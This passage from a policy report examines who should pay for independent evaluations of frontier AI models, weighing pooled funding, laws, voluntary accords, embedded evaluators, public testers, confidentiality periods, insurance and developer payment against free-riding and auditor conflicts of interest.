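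If a law instead required each developer in the commissioning game to run the $1 million test, the test would always happen. But all five would pay for it, and each would gain $3 million, the same as if they had been free to wait. A pool is cheaper when one answer serves everyone, but separate tests make more sense when each developer needs an answer about its own model.

The EU code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it. A developer can avoid this requirement for a particular risk if its model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. Brundage and colleagues note that the duty also depends on finding qualified assessors, so a shortage of evaluators weakens it. They add that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code as of January 2026.

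That shortage is a problem for any audit duty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government bodies have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They think this workforce could not immediately give every developer the most thorough audits, though less demanding ones are probably achievable with more staff. In the earlier queue example, a 20% rise in requests tripled the average time to a result. A duty with tight deadlines could also encourage auditors to produce many superficial reports.

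California's laws might ease this shortage or make it worse. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" after checking their expertise. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them charge reasonable market rates, but their fees may not depend on what they find. Where practicable, the state must also accept reports that a company has prepared for similar requirements, which should reduce duplicate work.

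Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations, but the law gives them a mild reason to, because a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Approval may also help customers tell a competent auditor from a poor one. But the designated organisations report to the state on their methods and funding, not on each company's results, so other developers may learn little from the audits.

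From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out the audits it covers. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also describes a ban on auditors seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. Registration may make audits more trustworthy, but it could also discourage small evaluators from entering the market, at least at first.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

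On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team to check them, and an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors on the company's board will receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary.

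The accord leaves each company free to choose its own evaluator. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not cover payment or publication.

If every company keeps its promise, there will be more outside checks. A company could still pay for work a rival has already done, because each company's findings go to its own board. The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could spread better testing methods, and perhaps warnings about shared dangers, without revealing each company's results.

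Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further on access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement for embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

Embedded evaluators can work between releases and examine systems that developers can't safely share outside the company, but someone still has to pay them. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so donors have to cover the salaries of its staff at Anthropic, while Anthropic bears the cost of hosting them and giving them access. Rivals could benefit from the findings without paying.

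How much rivals learn will depend on what the evaluators can publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and control its text. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make the developer look bad. These rules would make the findings more useful to others, but they could also make developers less willing to host evaluators.

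The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined the minimum conditions for them to be credible. The forum also issued the AEF-1 standard, with its guideline of 20 business days. Common conditions make it harder for a developer to choose whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms. But they work only if enough evaluators are willing to refuse work that doesn't meet them, and an evaluator that refuses may lose its only chance to test the model before release.

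### Public evaluators

When a public body pays for an evaluation, developers don't have to agree on how to split the cost. In the commissioning example, taxpayers would spend $1 million to give the five developers a combined $20 million. If the result also helped prevent harm to the public, the case for using public money would be stronger.

However, the body has to announce which tests it will and won't run, because otherwise the possibility of a public test can lead developers to wait, as in the earlier example. Developers could then rely on the tests it plans to run and make their own arrangements for the rest.

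Public evaluators can also see information that companies would never give a rival. But other developers may learn little from the work. Brundage and colleagues say public reporting on government assessments is uncommon and limited, though they single out the UK's AI Security Institute for sharing a relatively large amount.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the US government to examine frontier models before their release. The signed order allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). If these are calendar days, that is about 21 working days, close to the period in AEF-1. In August, leading developers met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the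 government was not publishing them. Smaller developers can't easily use unpublished rules to improve their own testing.

Governments can also wait for one another to pay for tests. A British test of a widely used model helps people in other countries, who don't pay British taxes. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, the European Commission and six others have formed a network of public evaluators. In July 2025, nine of them announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Joint work can save countries from each building the same test, though secrecy about national security will limit what they share.

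### A period of exclusive use

Another way to reward the developer that pays for an evaluation is to let it keep the result private for a while before publishing it. Developers already do something similar when they use a result privately until release day and then put it in a system card. Patents use a related principle: an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosure.

In the commissioning game, nobody commissioned the test 18% of the time when others got the full value of the result, and 3% of the time when they got 80% of it. Delaying publication can have the same effect by giving the party that commissioned the test exclusive use of the result for a while. The more urgent the information, the shorter the delay needs to be. If the result loses 10% of its value each month, a delay of about two months reduces its value to others to 80%. If it loses 1% a month, the delay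 has to last about 22 months.

The two-month delay is a serious drawback for hazard results, because while it lasts each of the other developers loses about $800,000 of the result's value and their customers remain exposed to the danger. A slightly longer delay would also make all five developers pay for the same test.

Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. An evaluator could similarly warn every affected developer at once and wait before telling the public. This protects users, but it doesn't solve free-riding, because rivals learn of the danger as early as the developer that paid for the evaluation.

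Exclusive use suits direction results better. If a developer earns an extra $500,000 a month while it alone knows about a new market, it recovers the cost of a $1 million test in two months. Publishing the result then lets others enter the market. A shorter period of exclusive use might leave the test unfunded, and a longer one would give the developer more than it needs.

It is hard to know in advance how long a confidentiality period should be. In Hodgson's oil simulations, the actual period did worse than both a shorter and a longer one, so an intermediate length is not always best.

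### Insurance

An insurer that covers several developers has a reason to pay for research that helps them all. Suppose knowing about a danger lets each of five developers avoid an expected loss of $4 million, and one insurer would cover half of each loss. A $1 million test that revealed the danger would save the insurer $10 million in expected claims. The insurer would also want every developer to know the result.

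But insurance weakens a developer's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. If developers bear only half of each loss and their premiums don't change with their behaviour, the test is worth $2 million to each of them instead of $4 million. The chance that none of them commissions it then rises from 18% to 42%. The industry is better off only if the insurer does enough to make up for this.

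An insurer can monitor the companies it covers, charge safer ones less or refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards. Trout found that some insurers spread good practices and funded safety research, but others underpriced their policies to win customers and failed to cooperate with one another. He argues that insurance can do most to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that mainly affect people other than the insured company's customers, where market pressure is weakest.

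If five insurers each covered one developer, they would have the same reason to free-ride on one another as the developers do. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would require developers to buy cover for catastrophes and would not let them meet this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself.

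A mutual of this kind would be much like a pooled fund that also pays claims. It would be harder to start because insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. One disaster could also hit many policyholders at once. An insurer counts only the losses its policies cover, so it may still spend too little on dangers whose harm would far exceed the policy limits. Trout does not expect a suitable market to develop without government action.

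### Developer payment and its conflicts of interest

Having the developer pay is the easiest arrangement to set up, since the developer wants an assessment and has the money. It also spares charities and taxpayers the expense. Illinois and California both allow it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois bill also bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

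These rules stop a company from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope that a favourable report will lead to more work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a flat $1 million a year, whatever the results, and the evaluator expects the contract to last another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, it costs the evaluator an expected $1 million in future fees.

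Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Arthur Andersen failed to act on signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. AI evaluators would not be fully independent even if developers stopped paying them, because they would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

The history of credit ratings shows how free-riding can lead to this kind of conflict. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. At first they sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s the main agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings with people who hadn't paid for them. The issuers had a stronger reason to pay, but they also wanted high ratings.

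In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) tested whether charging issuers affected ratings by comparing Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's began charging issuers first, and its ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two doing so. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred among bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had more reason to please the issuer.

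This is good evidence that who pays can influence a judgement, because Moody's ratings provide a comparison. It doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate. A rating agency also has many bond issuers as customers, while an AI evaluator may depend on two or three.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers more direct evidence on how to reduce the conflict. Industrial plants there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

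For these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

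The trial changed several things at once, so its main results don't show how much central payment would achieve without random assignment or repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement of chimney smoke is also easier than repeating an expert's judgement of an AI model. But Illinois will let large developers choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The law's publication rules and its ban on payment by result may help, though the trial provides no evidence that such rules would be enough.

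Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could repeat a sample of tests and withdraw accreditation from evaluators who did poor work. Since a model can change within days, the developer would have to preserve the version first tested so that the tests could be repeated.

Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only two teams can test a model for biological risks, the developer and the evaluators both know they will meet repeatedly, and the evaluators know they will need the developer's cooperation again. A central fund could still set the evaluators' fees and guarantee them work after a critical report, but developers would also have to give up the power to refuse them access.
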